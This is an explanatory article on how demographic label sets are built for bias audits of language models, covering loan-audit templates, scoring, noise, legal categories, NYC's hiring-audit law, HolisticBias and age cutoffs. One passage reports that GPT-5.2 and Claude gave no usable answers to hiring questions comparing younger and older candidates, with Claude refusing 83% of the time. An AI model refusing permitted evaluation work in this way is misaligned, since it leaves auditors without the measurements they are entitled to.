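# Demographic label sets in audits of language model bias: how they are built and where they fail

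## What a label set does in a bias audit

A bias audit of a language model tests whether the model treats people differently based on who they are. The auditor writes a prompt about a person, changes only the words that describe that person's age, disability, gender, race or nationality, and compares the model's outputs. The design comes from the social sciences, where researchers have sent employers, landlords and lenders applications that differ only in a characteristic such as race. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) adapts this design to language models and cites social science examples going back to 1970.

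Before the test can run, someone has to decide which groups to include and which words will stand for them. The result is a label set, or taxonomy, which lists all the axes, categories and labels that the audit uses.

### A loan audit, step by step

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a model that screens loan applications treats older people worse. The axis, meaning the dimension of identity under test, is age. The auditor splits it into categories, say adults under 40 and adults over 65, and gives each category a label, the words that go into the prompt. Here the labels are "a 30-year-old applicant" and "a 70-year-old applicant". These choices leave out people aged 40 to 65 and use one exact age to represent everyone over 65. Another auditor might have written "elderly" or "retired" instead.

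The labels go into a template, a fixed text with a slot:

> [LABEL] earns $50,000 a year, has missed no payments and asks to borrow $10,000. Should the bank approve the loan? Answer yes or no.

Most models pick their words partly at random, so the auditor submits each version 200 times and counts a "yes" as 1 and a "no" as 0. Suppose the model approves the 30-year-old 164 times and the 70-year-old 148 times. The approval rates are 82% and 74%, so the measured bias is 74 − 82 = −8 percentage points. The 30-year-old is the comparison group, meaning that the auditor subtracts the 30-year-old's rate from the 70-year-old's. Swapping the two would turn −8 into +8.

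Published audits follow the same steps on a larger scale. Tamkin and colleagues wrote templates for 70 decisions, from loans to visas, and filled an age slot with every tenth year from 20 to 100, crossed with three genders and five racial categories. That made 9,450 prompts. Anthropic's Claude 2.0, a current model at the time, was less favourable to people over 60. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes a credit test that is closer to the invented loan. It fixes the applicant's income, savings, debts and credit score, varies "young" and "old" along with four other attributes, and asks 18 models for a rating from 0 to 100. Old applicants scored 0.41 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.71. Older people fared worse in both audits, but the sizes of the effects are hard to compare because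 "old" is a different label from "70-year-old" and a fraction of a rating point doesn't correspond to a fixed number of refused loans.

Everything outside the slot has to stay the same for both groups, and this is easy to get wrong. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran audits of hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name varied. In one side test, rewording the instructions seemed to shift the results for Black-named applicants by −0.32, but the groups had been tested on different applications. When the comparison used the same applications, the effect shrank to −0.01.

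An audit also needs a list of labels. It cannot test a group that no label names, and no list can name every group. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), who introduced the HolisticBias label set in *I'm sorry to hear that*, point out that choosing terms and grouping them already adopts a taxonomy, even if no one writes it down, and that the people it omits are mostly those whom society has already marginalized. Their own list has nearly 600 terms on 13 axes but is limited to American English. Tamkin and colleagues name religion, income, health and veteran status among the characteristics they left out. Such omissions change findings. Chupilkin included education, and in the credit test white men without degrees came last of eight groups, 2.94 points below Black women with degrees. About half of that gap is associated with the degree, and an audit of race and gender alone would have missed it.

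### What the auditor scores

The loan audit scored a decision. Auditors also score the probability that a model gives a sentence, and the text that a model writes. (A survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, draws the lines a little differently: it treats decisions as a kind of generated text and adds a category for embeddings, the strings of numbers with which a model represents words. Embedding scores tend to be less reliable, according to *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), because bias in those numbers does not always reach the text.)

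**Probability.** A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so an auditor can score a sentence that the model never wrote. The usual summary is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of n words to which the model gives the probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how improbable a sentence is under a language model. If the model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Smith and colleagues put labels into the template "I love [people of this kind]" and found that GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave "working-class" a lower perplexity than "upper-class". It is unclear what such a result implies about how the model treats these groups. A phrase can be improbable because people seldom write it, and *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*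 (2025) cites research in which probability scores did not track discriminatory decisions.

In a text-based audit, the auditor lets the model write freely and then measures the tone or content of the result. In the loan case, the model might draft a letter to each applicant and the auditor might compare how warm the letters are. Smith and colleagues did this with chatbots, using a second program to sort the replies into 217 styles. One chatbot, BlenderBot 2.0, responded to a user who introduced himself as an autistic dad with "I'm sorry to hear that". A yes/no score would not capture that kind of reply. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the method also works on closed models, such as ChatGPT. Its weakness is that the second program can add its own biases to the score.

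An audit can ask the model for a decision or rating, which may be a yes or no, a number, or a ranking of several candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran collected all three. Decisions are easy to count and close to the use that worries people, but they give no result when the model declines to choose. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) describes hiring questions that set younger candidates against older ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude gave no usable answers, so neither received a score on that test, which is different from a score of zero. Claude refused outright 83% of the time and hedged the rest.

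The kinds overlap. Tamkin and colleagues asked for a yes/no decision but measured the probability of "yes" as the next word, which avoids asking 200 times. They then converted it to log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because percentages compress differences near 0 and 100. The invented gap, 82% against 74%, is −0.47 on that scale. A gap of 98% against 90% is also 8 points, but it is −1.69 in log odds and means five times as many refusals.

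### When a difference is a bias

Whether the −8 points count as bias depends on the definition. Smith and colleagues define bias broadly, as any difference between groups in a model's outputs or probabilities that results from the identity words in the input. They leave users of their list to decide which of these differences are harmful and which are benign. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, a difference between groups in a setting where group membership should not affect the outcome. Under this definition, the template has to rule out legitimate reasons for a difference. The paper's salary questions do this by supplying every legitimate ground for setting pay, so race and gender should not affect the answer. An auditor who wants to call the loan gap unjustified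 has to argue similarly that age should not affect the credit decision.

In medicine, the right answer often depends on age, so a gap between age labels doesn't necessarily show bias. Suppose an audit asks whether a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old, both with no symptoms and average risk, should have routine screening for colorectal cancer. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2021) recommends screening from age 45, and strongly recommends it from 50 to 75. A model that always answers "yes" for the 70-year-old and "no" for the 30-year-old is right both times despite a gap of 100 percentage points, while a model that gives both the same answer has no gap but gives one of them bad advice.

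Most audits cannot recognise when a model is right to treat groups differently. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. They built a benchmark in which half the questions require distinguishing between groups and half require treating them alike. Two models that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on established fairness tests, including BBQ, seldom scored above 0.75 on the new one. Prompts telling a model to be unbiased mostly made it worse at recognising real differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models often have the knowledge but default to equal treatment because it is the easier answer. An audit that scores every difference as bias would reward that default. Having each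 model decide whether group membership mattered before it answered gave the best score in 28 of 40 pairings of model and test.

One remedy is to specify before the test which differences are acceptable and in which direction. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this for an audit of a clinical model in *Instability Floors*. They accept more referrals and earlier follow-up for patients with limited English, but not fewer referrals or later follow-up. They accept no differences by age in advance, because under-treating old people in emergencies and over-treating them at the end of life are both documented harms. No clinician has confirmed these choices, and the cancer example shows how much such choices depend on the particular question.

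### Three sources of a measured gap

Even if the auditor has decided that age should not matter to the loan, the −8 points may still come from the model, the labels or chance.

Chance is the easiest to estimate. With 200 answers per label, the 95% confidence interval around −8 runs from about −16 to just above 0, so the data do not quite rule out a model that treats both applicants alike. With 800 answers per label and the same rates, the interval would run from −12 to −4. Real models' answers vary enough between identical runs for this to matter. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave a clinical model sixteen patient cases, ran each one ten times with nothing changed, and compared the runs in pairs. The model's yes/no actions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Turning off the random choice of words reduced the figure to zero for three of four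 models running on the researchers' own machine, but a model reached through a company's servers still gave different answers across identical runs.

This instability spoils a popular score, the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the decision changes when the label changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that for a yes/no decision

expected flip rate = average rate of self-disagreement under the two labels + (gap)²

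In the loan example, two answers about the 30-year-old disagree 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 = 29.5% of the time, and two about the 70-year-old disagree 38.5% of the time. An answer about one and an answer about the other disagree 34.6% of the time, which is the average of those two rates, 34.0%, plus 0.6 points from squaring the 0.08 gap in approval rates. If an auditor reported this as the rate at which the decision flips, almost all of it would be noise. The difference in approval rates shows both the size of the gap and its direction.

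Noise can hide a real gap or produce a false one. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested four openly downloadable models and found no racial or sex difference in opioid decisions that remained significant after statistical correction. They add that their data were compatible with differences of about 20 percentage points, so they do not claim to have shown that no difference exists.

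The labels are harder to deal with because a model may react to their wording as well as their meaning. "A 70-year-old applicant" and "a 30-year-old applicant" differ in both. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) found that models changed their answer in 10.5% of cases across three equivalent phrasings of a question about a stereotype, compared with 6.3% across three identical calls. That test kept the group's name the same. Tonneau and colleagues varied the cue that signals group membership in a prompt (a stated label, a name, a dialect), and the gap between Black and white users changed in size and sometimes in direction.

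To separate these effects, Bellibatlu and colleagues add three control prompts to the demographic ones. The first repeats the original exactly, to measure random variation. The second adds an irrelevant detail, eye colour, and the third adds an invented nationality, to detect reactions to rare words. They would count a demographic gap only to the extent that it exceeds the largest gap produced by the controls. In a pilot with four cases, the exact repeat changed 5 of 24 outcomes and the largest demographic contrast changed 6. The pilot was far too small to be conclusive, and a wording error in one prompt contaminated the comparison, but without the repeat those 6 changes would have looked like evidence of a demographic effect.

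A gap between groups is evidence about the model only to the extent that chance and wording can't explain it. A gap that persists when the prompt changes form is stronger evidence than one that appears in a single template. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their questions in six styles, including a list of pros and cons, an emotional plea and a version full of typing errors, and found that the differences varied in size but not in direction. But they always gave age as a number, so their results cannot show whether "elderly" would have produced the same gap as "80-year-old".

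## Choosing the axes and drafting the first list

An auditor has to decide which axes to test, such as age, before choosing labels for them, such as "elderly" or "70-year-old". Auditors take their categories from four sources: anti-discrimination law, official statistics, word lists expanded by a program, and people from the groups concerned. Law and statistics supply axes and categories but few usable labels. Most labels come from the word lists and from members of the groups, so a label set usually draws on several of these sources.

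### Anti-discrimination law

The main reason to start from the law is that it lists the characteristics over which an applicant can sue a bank or employer for discrimination. The American, British and European lists overlap heavily but are not identical.

| Characteristic | US federal employment law | UK Equality Act 2010 | EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | From 40 upwards | Yes | Yes |
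| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Race and ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nationality | National origin | As part of race | In a separate clause, within the scope of the EU treaties |
| Religion | Yes | Religion or belief | Religion or belief |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gender identity | As part of sex | "Gender reassignment" | Not named |
| Sexual orientation | As part of sex | Yes | Yes |
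| Pregnancy | As part of sex | Yes | Not named |
| Also listed | Genetic information | Marriage and civil partnership | Genetic features, language, political opinion, social origin, property, birth, membership of a national minority |

The American column combines several statutes. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Congress added age in 1967 and disability in 1990, and in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. The relevant list also depends on the kind of decision being audited. US lending law adds marital status and income from public assistance, so a bank that copied its axes from a hiring audit would miss both.

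*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts nine axes by how widely the law protects them. It counts seven as broadly protected: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, and religion. The other two, socioeconomic status and physical appearance, are protected only in some places, for example by French labour law and Berlin's anti-discrimination law. The division is useful but rough. The paper gives the Civil Rights Act as an example of broad protection, but the Act covers neither age nor disability, and the "social origin" and "property" grounds in the EU Charter come close to socioeconomic status.

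Legal lists leave gaps. For instance, none of the laws in the table names education, although it mattered in Chupilkin's credit test. Statutes are also a poor source of wording, since few people would describe themselves with the phrase "gender reassignment".

### New York City's hiring audits

A law can go further and prescribe an audit's categories. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The test need only cover the groups that employers already report to the federal government on Form EEO-1: two sexes, seven race or ethnicity categories and the 14 combinations of the two.

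Such an audit works differently from the loan audit, because nobody changes the words in a prompt. The auditor takes records of real applicants, groups them by recorded sex and race, and calculates for each group

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

New York City doesn't let employers use software to guess an applicant's race or sex. If an employer has too few records, the auditor may use test data instead, and the city has set no requirements for how to make it. The test data could therefore include invented applicants, who would need demographic labels.

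When calculating impact ratios, an auditor may exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the City of New York's own worked example, 17 of the 2,571 applicants are Native American or Alaska Native women, and the tool selects seven of them. Their impact ratio is 0.789, the only one in the example below 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, US regulators treat ratios below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But because these women make up only 0.7% of the data, the auditor could exclude their ratio. The published summary would still have to include the group's size, its selection rate and a reason for the exclusion.

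There is a case for the exclusion, since one more selection among those 17 women would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But a percentage cutoff is a crude way to handle small groups. In the city's second example, which has 168 applicants, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the data, so they stay in. Three of them score above the median, which ties them for the highest rate of any group. If the fourth had too, every other group's impact ratio would have fallen by a quarter.

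Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied 116 audits that employers, vendors and auditors published under the law up to November 2024. They cite research finding that industry lobbying helped keep the law's focus off disability, pregnancy and age. A tool could therefore reject every applicant over 60 and still have an impact ratio of 1.00 for every group the audit covers. *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the law's term, "bias audit", because the audits measure only one kind of bias, against a narrow set of groups. Gerchick and colleagues also describe gaps within that set. In an earlier collection of 13 audit reports, a fifth of the impact ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

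The law is still in force, but the city has enforced it weakly. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) is responsible for it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the detailed rule took effect on 5 July 2023. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Hoodline (2026) reported that DCWP had received two complaints in the period under review, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential breaches among the companies examined.

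Two later developments have increased pressure on employers, but neither adds an axis to the required audit. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described an agency with more money and staff and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

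### Official statistics

The EEO-1 form collects statistics, and a census offers similar categories for the whole population. An auditor who uses these categories can check whether a sample resembles the population, weight groups by size and compare results with other data. The auditor also does not have to invent a classification of race, which any reader could dispute.

Smith and colleagues drew on the census in two places when they built HolisticBias, the long label set from 2022. They modelled its race categories on the 2020 US census. To keep the list manageable, they limited nationalities to the United States and ten other countries where relatively many US immigrants were born. The list includes Mexico, India and Vietnam but not Nigeria or Germany, so an auditor who wants to know how a model treats Nigerians has to add the label.

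Population size is a reasonable way to shorten a list of groups, but it is a weak guide to where a model is biased. A model may handle rare groups worse than common ones because they appear less often in its training text. Census wording also makes awkward labels. A loan applicant is unlikely to describe herself as "Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander (Not Hispanic or Latino)", and a model might react more to the phrase's official tone than to the group it names, so auditors have to translate the category into words that people use.

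### Building HolisticBias

Smith and colleagues built HolisticBias in stages, using word lists and reviewers. They started by brainstorming sample terms for each axis.

They then expanded the list by program, using word embeddings from a tool called fastText. One can treat each word's string of numbers as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The usual measure of how close two words a and b are is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

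similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is near 1 if the words occur in similar contexts. For every term on the list, the researchers picked out the relevant words from its 50 nearest neighbours. They also searched WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, for synonyms and antonyms.

Embedding neighbours can turn up slang and recent coinages that a reference work lacks, but closeness in an embedding reflects usage and doesn't prove that two words name similar people. "Old" and "young" occur in much the same sentences, and so do "old" and "frail". Antonyms help find majority groups, which people tend to forget when they draw up a list. Without "nondisabled", an audit of disability has no labelled comparison group. Even so, HolisticBias includes "blind" and "Deaf" but not "sighted" or "hearing".

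A program will also add unnecessary words. The body type axis contains "gigantic", "miniature", "heftier" and "littler", which look as if they came from a thesaurus, although the published list doesn't record how each term was added.

In the next stage, the researchers invited people who identified with particular groups to comment and to add terms from their own experience. More than two dozen took part, including specialists in inclusive research, racial justice and preferred language for disability, and members of Asian American and Pacific Islander, Black, Latinx and LGBTQ+ communities. Such reviewers can catch what the other sources miss, such as a word that is common in print but that the people it describes dislike, or one that they use daily but that rarely appears in formal text.

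Two dozen people cannot represent every group on 13 axes, though. The published list marks terms as reviewed for acceptability on only four axes: ability, body type, nationality, and race and ethnicity. Terms for age, religion and socioeconomic class, for example, have no such marks. Reviewers also disagreed, and the researchers tagged many disputed terms rather than deleting them.

Finally, they added eight nonce words, such as "blicket", to see how a model reacts to a label it doesn't know. These form an axis of their own, so HolisticBias has 12 axes of identity and one control. (The control is a little impure, since "doff", "tannin" and "fitch" are real English words.)

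The finished list has 594 terms. Combining them with 30 nouns for people ("woman", "grandpa", "veteran") and 26 templates, such as "What do you think about [people of this kind]?", would give 463,320 sentences. However, seven terms, including "Latina" and "lesbian", go only with nouns of one gender. This removes 137 term-noun pairs, or 3,562 sentences, leaving 459,758.

Smith and colleagues group the terms within each axis into buckets, which are roughly what other auditors would call categories. For example, "octogenarian" is in the "old" bucket of the age axis. Buckets let an auditor report one result for old people instead of one for each of several dozen terms. In the published list, however, one recurring bucket is based on grammar and holds every phrase that follows the noun. "Blind" and "low-vision" are in the "visual" bucket, while "with low vision" is in "after the noun", together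 with "with a stutter" and "who uses a wheelchair". Person-first language nearly always follows the noun, so an auditor who averages the visual bucket would unintentionally leave out the person-first labels. Regrouping the terms by meaning first would avoid this.

The researchers describe HolisticBias as a living dataset and accept additions through its public code page. This suits a changing vocabulary, but two audits that use HolisticBias may have used different words, so a report should identify the version used or print the list.

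### Four other label sets

Several smaller label sets existed before HolisticBias, and another appeared the same year. These sets differ in their categories and in the tasks they use to test a model.

SEAT (May and colleagues, 2019) puts names and group words into neutral sentences and measures whether the model's embeddings of these sentences are closer to those of, for example, pleasant or unpleasant words. For StereoSet (Nadeem and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers, who are paid online for small tasks, received a target word and wrote three continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that is irrelevant. The auditor checks which continuation the model assigns the highest probability. For CrowS-Pairs (Nangia and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences about different groups, with one sentence expressing a stereotype more strongly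 than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

BBQ (Parrish and colleagues, 2022) consists of multiple-choice questions. In a typical item, two neighbours, aged 25 and 78, might ring a helpdesk, and the question would be which of them had forgotten a password. The text doesn't include that information, so the right answer is that it can't be determined, and a model that picks the 78-year-old is relying on a stereotype. A second version adds the missing fact to test whether the model will accept an answer that contradicts the stereotype.

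| Label set | Axes | Terms | Size | Where the categories came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT | About 5: gender, race or ethnicity, nationality, age, personality traits | 479, including 127 names | 4,506 sentences | Mostly psychological tests of unconscious association, by way of an earlier test for word embeddings |
| StereoSet | 4: gender, profession, race, religion | 321 | 50,985 sentences, in groups of three | The researchers' choice of axes, with target words from the database Wikidata |
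| CrowS-Pairs | 9: age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status | No fixed list | 3,016 sentences, in pairs | Largely the protected categories of the US employment regulator, the EEOC |
| BBQ | The same 9 | Varies by template | 58,492 questions | Largely the EEOC's categories |
| HolisticBias | 13, including the nonce words | 594 | 459,758 sentences | Brainstorming, the US census, word lists and reviewers |

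The source of the categories largely explains the gaps. SEAT uses groups that psychologists had already studied in people, and it has no axis for disability. StereoSet has no axis for disability, age or sexual orientation, so a good score on it is no evidence about bias in any of these areas.

CrowS-Pairs and BBQ use the same nine axes, which Majumdar and colleagues sorted by legal protection in 2025. Researchers included physical appearance and socioeconomic status from the start, although US federal law protects neither, and later work has kept both.

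The size column is a poor guide to how many groups a dataset covers. HolisticBias has about 150 times as many sentences as CrowS-Pairs, but most of its terms account for 780 sentences each. Adding a 27th template would produce more than 17,000 new sentences but cover no new groups. The handwritten sets vary more from item to item, but Smith and colleagues point out that crowdworkers often misunderstand their instructions and that the cost keeps such sets small. With a list of terms, an auditor can also trace a bad result to one word and check how common that word is.

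### Terms that belong to two axes

HolisticBias lists some terms under two axes. "Queer" appears under both gender and sexual orientation, and "glasses-wearing" under both ability and body type. "Blue-collar" and "white-collar" are each classed as a job status on one axis and a cultural stereotype on another.

Each of these double entries is defensible, but they affect the scores. An average over all the terms counts "queer" twice, and an unusual result for it will raise the scores of both axes, so one finding looks like two. The term also carries more weight on the shorter axis. If an audit scores each axis by comparing every pair of its terms, "queer" appears in 16 of the 136 pairs (12%) on the sexual orientation axis but only 45 of the 1,035 pairs (4%) on the much longer gender axis. The comparison also means something different on each axis, because "queer" is compared with "straight"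 on one and "cisgender" on the other.

An auditor can find exact repeats by sorting the list alphabetically. Near repeats take more care to find. For example, the body type axis has "visually impaired" and the ability axis has "who is visually impaired".

Different label sets also classify the same people differently, as Majumdar and colleagues found when they combined twelve existing datasets to test whether models can detect text that attacks or stereotypes a group. StereoSet classifies bias against Arabs as racial, while RedditBias classifies it as religious. HolisticBias follows the 2020 census and places "Middle Eastern" under "white." A comparison of religious bias across these datasets would therefore cover different groups of people in each.

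The solution in the 2025 study was to write down rules and apply them to every dataset:

- Bias against Arabs or Middle Eastern people counts as race, and religion is kept for texts about a faith, such as those about Muslims.
- "Chinese" and "Mexican" count as nationality, while "Asian" and "Hispanic" count as race.
- Bias against transgender people counts as gender rather than sexual orientation, and so does bias against pregnant people.
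- Bias against Jewish people counts as both race and religion.

The last rule is possible because one text can carry several labels. A detector checks each text for each of the nine axes separately, and a text that matches none counts as unbiased. The combined collection has 46,781 texts, of which about 70% are biased. Roughly 12% of the biased texts, or some 3,900, target more than one axis, most often gender together with either sexual orientation or race. With only one label per text, each of these would have been recorded under a single axis.

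Another team could justify different rules. The rules also apply only to the labels in the older datasets, since nobody reread the texts. But they are explicit, so a reader can see how "Arab" was classified and recalculate if necessary. The same method would work in an audit that varies labels. Each label can be tagged with every axis it belongs to, so that "queer" counts in the results for both its axes but only once in the total.

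### Long lists and short ones

A long list leaves fewer groups untested. Smith and colleagues say that omitting a group is itself a harm, because it treats the group as not worth measuring. They also consider bias-reduction methods that need no list. These methods avoid classifying people, but nobody can check whom they cover, and nobody is accountable for that choice.

A long list helps auditors find problems they hadn't thought to look for. For example, BlenderBot 2.0 responded to the word "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of colour) by asking what it meant, which few auditors would have suspected beforehand.

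A long list can still cover the axes unevenly. HolisticBias has about 150 terms for body type and about 30 for race and ethnicity. By its own account, it includes only a handful of nationalities and the most basic racial terms. Averaging over the whole list would therefore give body type five times the weight of race and ethnicity, which is probably not what an auditor wants. Averaging within each axis first avoids this.

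A short list lets the auditor measure each group more precisely. Suppose the bank can collect 10,000 answers from its model. If it tests two labels, each gets 5,000 answers, and an approval rate of 82% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. If it tests all 594 terms, each gets about 17 answers and the margin is 18 points, more than twice the gap between the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old in the invented loan audit.

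Short lists also make it practical to combine axes, as Tamkin and colleagues did with age, gender and race. HolisticBias describes each person with one term, plus any gender the noun conveys, so it has no sentences about someone who is both homeless and disabled. Smith and colleagues list this as a limitation. When a set covers few axes, its builders can spend their time on the wording, situations and stereotypes that matter to the groups it covers. WinoQueer, one of the datasets that Majumdar and colleagues used, covers only gender identity and sexual orientation.

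For a decision with legal consequences, such as a loan, the short list is better. The bank needs precise results for the groups that the law protects, and a margin of 18 points is too wide. The long list is better for finding labels that need closer testing. The bank could run all 594 terms with a small sample of answers for each, then retest the labels with the largest gaps on several thousand new answers each. The second run has to use new answers because some of the 594 noisy results will look extreme by chance.

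## Age: bands, exact years and words such as "elderly"

Age is already a number, but few audits test every year of life. The auditor has to choose which ages to include, where one group ends and the next begins, and whether to write a number or a word, and each choice can change the audit's result.

### What each kind of label adds

| Kind of label | Examples | Ages it covers | What else it conveys |
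|---|---|---|---|
| Exact year | "70-year-old" | One | Very little |
| Decade | "seventy-something" | Ten years | A casual tone |
| Life stage | "teenage", "middle-aged" | Unclear at the edges | The school, work or family life people expect at that stage |
| Generation | "Boomer", "Gen-Z" | A fixed range of birth years | Tastes, politics and sometimes mockery |
| Status | "retired" | Mostly later life | No job, and probably a pension |
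| Evaluative word | "elderly", "spry" | Old age, with no clear start | A judgement about health or vigour |

The label "retired" indicates job status as well as age. The loan template gives the applicant an income of $50,000 a year, which presumably comes from a pension for "a retired applicant" but could be a salary for "a 70-year-old applicant". A model might react to that difference. The auditor can separate the effects of age and job status by including a working and a retired applicant at both 50 and 70.

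"Senior" is ambiguous in a hiring audit because it can also describe rank, as in "a senior accountant". In 29News' *Exploring age bias and its impact on society* (2026), the gerontologist Sam Cradduck says that even "senior" can come across as ageist. "Spry" is a compliment only for someone the speaker expects to be frail, so few people would use it for a 25-year-old.

A generation label refers to birth years, so the ages it covers rise every year. Baby boomers are usually defined as people born from 1946 to 1964. At the end of 2022, the year HolisticBias appeared, they were 58 to 76, on both sides of the common cutoff at 65. By the end of 2029, all of them will be 65 or over, so an auditor who reruns "a Boomer applicant" in 2030 will be testing an older group. The model's associations may also be out of date, because much of the text about boomers dates from when they were younger. In HolisticBias,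 Smith and colleagues put their seven generation words on the "cultural" axis, next to "hippie" and "yuppie". That fits how people use the words, but an audit of the age axis won't show how a model reacts to "Boomer".

Exact years are the least ambiguous age labels, but they can clash with the rest of the prompt. One template that Tamkin and colleagues used describes an accountant with a few years of experience who would join a large firm as a junior employee. This career is ordinary for a 30-year-old but unusual for an 80-year-old, and the model may respond to that oddity. Tamkin and colleagues removed templates about children and students to avoid phrases like "a 90-year-old child". HolisticBias combines its age terms freely with its nouns, so it includes descriptions of teenage grandmothers and 90-year-old kids.

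The setting also affects what an age word suggests. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models on the statement that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and on its reverse. Nine favoured older workers, mostly by a small margin. In Chupilkin's credit test, however, "old" applicants received lower ratings than "young" ones. Perhaps "older workers" suggests experience, which matters more for a job than for a loan, though the two tests also used different models and asked for different things. The effect of age can also differ by gender. Stanford (2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT's résumés made women younger and less experienced than men, and older men received higher ratings even when the starting information was the same.

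### Where "young" ends

The HolisticBias age axis has 60 terms. Its "young" bucket covers exact ages from 20 to 40, "middle-aged" runs from 45 to 60, and "old" starts at 65. The ages rise in steps of five years, and each appears once in digits and once in words, so an auditor can check whether the format matters.

The less exact terms don't fit these boundaries well. For instance, "sixty-something" is in the middle-aged bucket, but "65-year-old" is in the old one. Half of the old bucket's 28 terms are exact ages, and the rest include "elderly", "senior", a job status ("retired") and a compliment ("spry"). It is better to report the exact ages and the words separately than to average over the whole bucket. If "elderly" gets much worse results than "75-year-old", the word itself probably explains part of the difference.

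Legal age thresholds differ from those in label sets. HolisticBias classes a 40-year-old as young, but US employment law protects people from age discrimination starting at 40. Regulation B, a US lending rule, defines "elderly" as 62 or older. The UK's Equality Act sets no minimum age, so it also protects young people.

A legal age threshold defines whom the law protects, but a model's behaviour need not change at that age. In 1996 the US Supreme Court ruled that a 56-year-old whose employer had replaced him with a 40-year-old could claim age discrimination, even though both were in the protected group. An audit that puts everyone aged 40 or over into one band could not detect that kind of treatment.

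### How the cutoff changes the gap

Suppose the bank tests two models with applicants of eight ages and gets these approval rates:

| Age | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 50% | 44% | 40% |
| Model B | 58% | 54% | 48% | 46% | 44% | 46% | 50% | 54% |

Model A treats everyone up to 50 alike and then becomes less generous. If the auditor splits the ages at 40, the younger band has an average of 60% and the older band has

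(60 + 60 + 58 + 50 + 44 + 40) / 6 = 52%

so the gap is 8 points. If the split is at 65, the averages are 59.6% and 44.7%, and the gap is about 15 points. The model's answers are the same in both cases. The cutoff at 40 gives a smaller gap because it puts the 40- and 50-year-olds, who lose nothing, in the same band as the 90-year-olds. Neither figure shows the full drop of 20 points between 50 and 90.

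These averages give every age equal weight, but a bank probably has more customers aged 70 than 90. If six of every ten applicants over 65 are 70, three are 80 and one is 90, their average approval rate is 47.2%, and the gap at the 65 cutoff shrinks from 14.9 to 12.4 points. Equal weights are better for describing the model, but to estimate the effect on customers it is better to use their actual age distribution. Auditors should state which weights they used.

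Model B approves applicants around 60 least often, so its approval rates form a U. With a cutoff at 65, both bands average exactly 50% and there is no gap. An audit that compared "a 30-year-old" with "a 90-year-old" would also find no gap, since both have a rate of 54%. Three bands show the dip, with rates of 56% for applicants under 40, 46% for those from 40 to 64, and 50% for those over 65. With a cutoff at 40, Model B has a gap of 8 points, the same as Model A, even though the two models have very different approval rates for 90-year-olds.

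Some auditors avoid bands by fitting a straight line to the results. For Model A, the best-fitting line falls by 3 points per decade, which implies that a 50-year-old is 9 points worse off than a 20-year-old, although their rates are equal. For Model B, the line falls by less than 5 points over 70 years and doesn't show a drop of 14 points.

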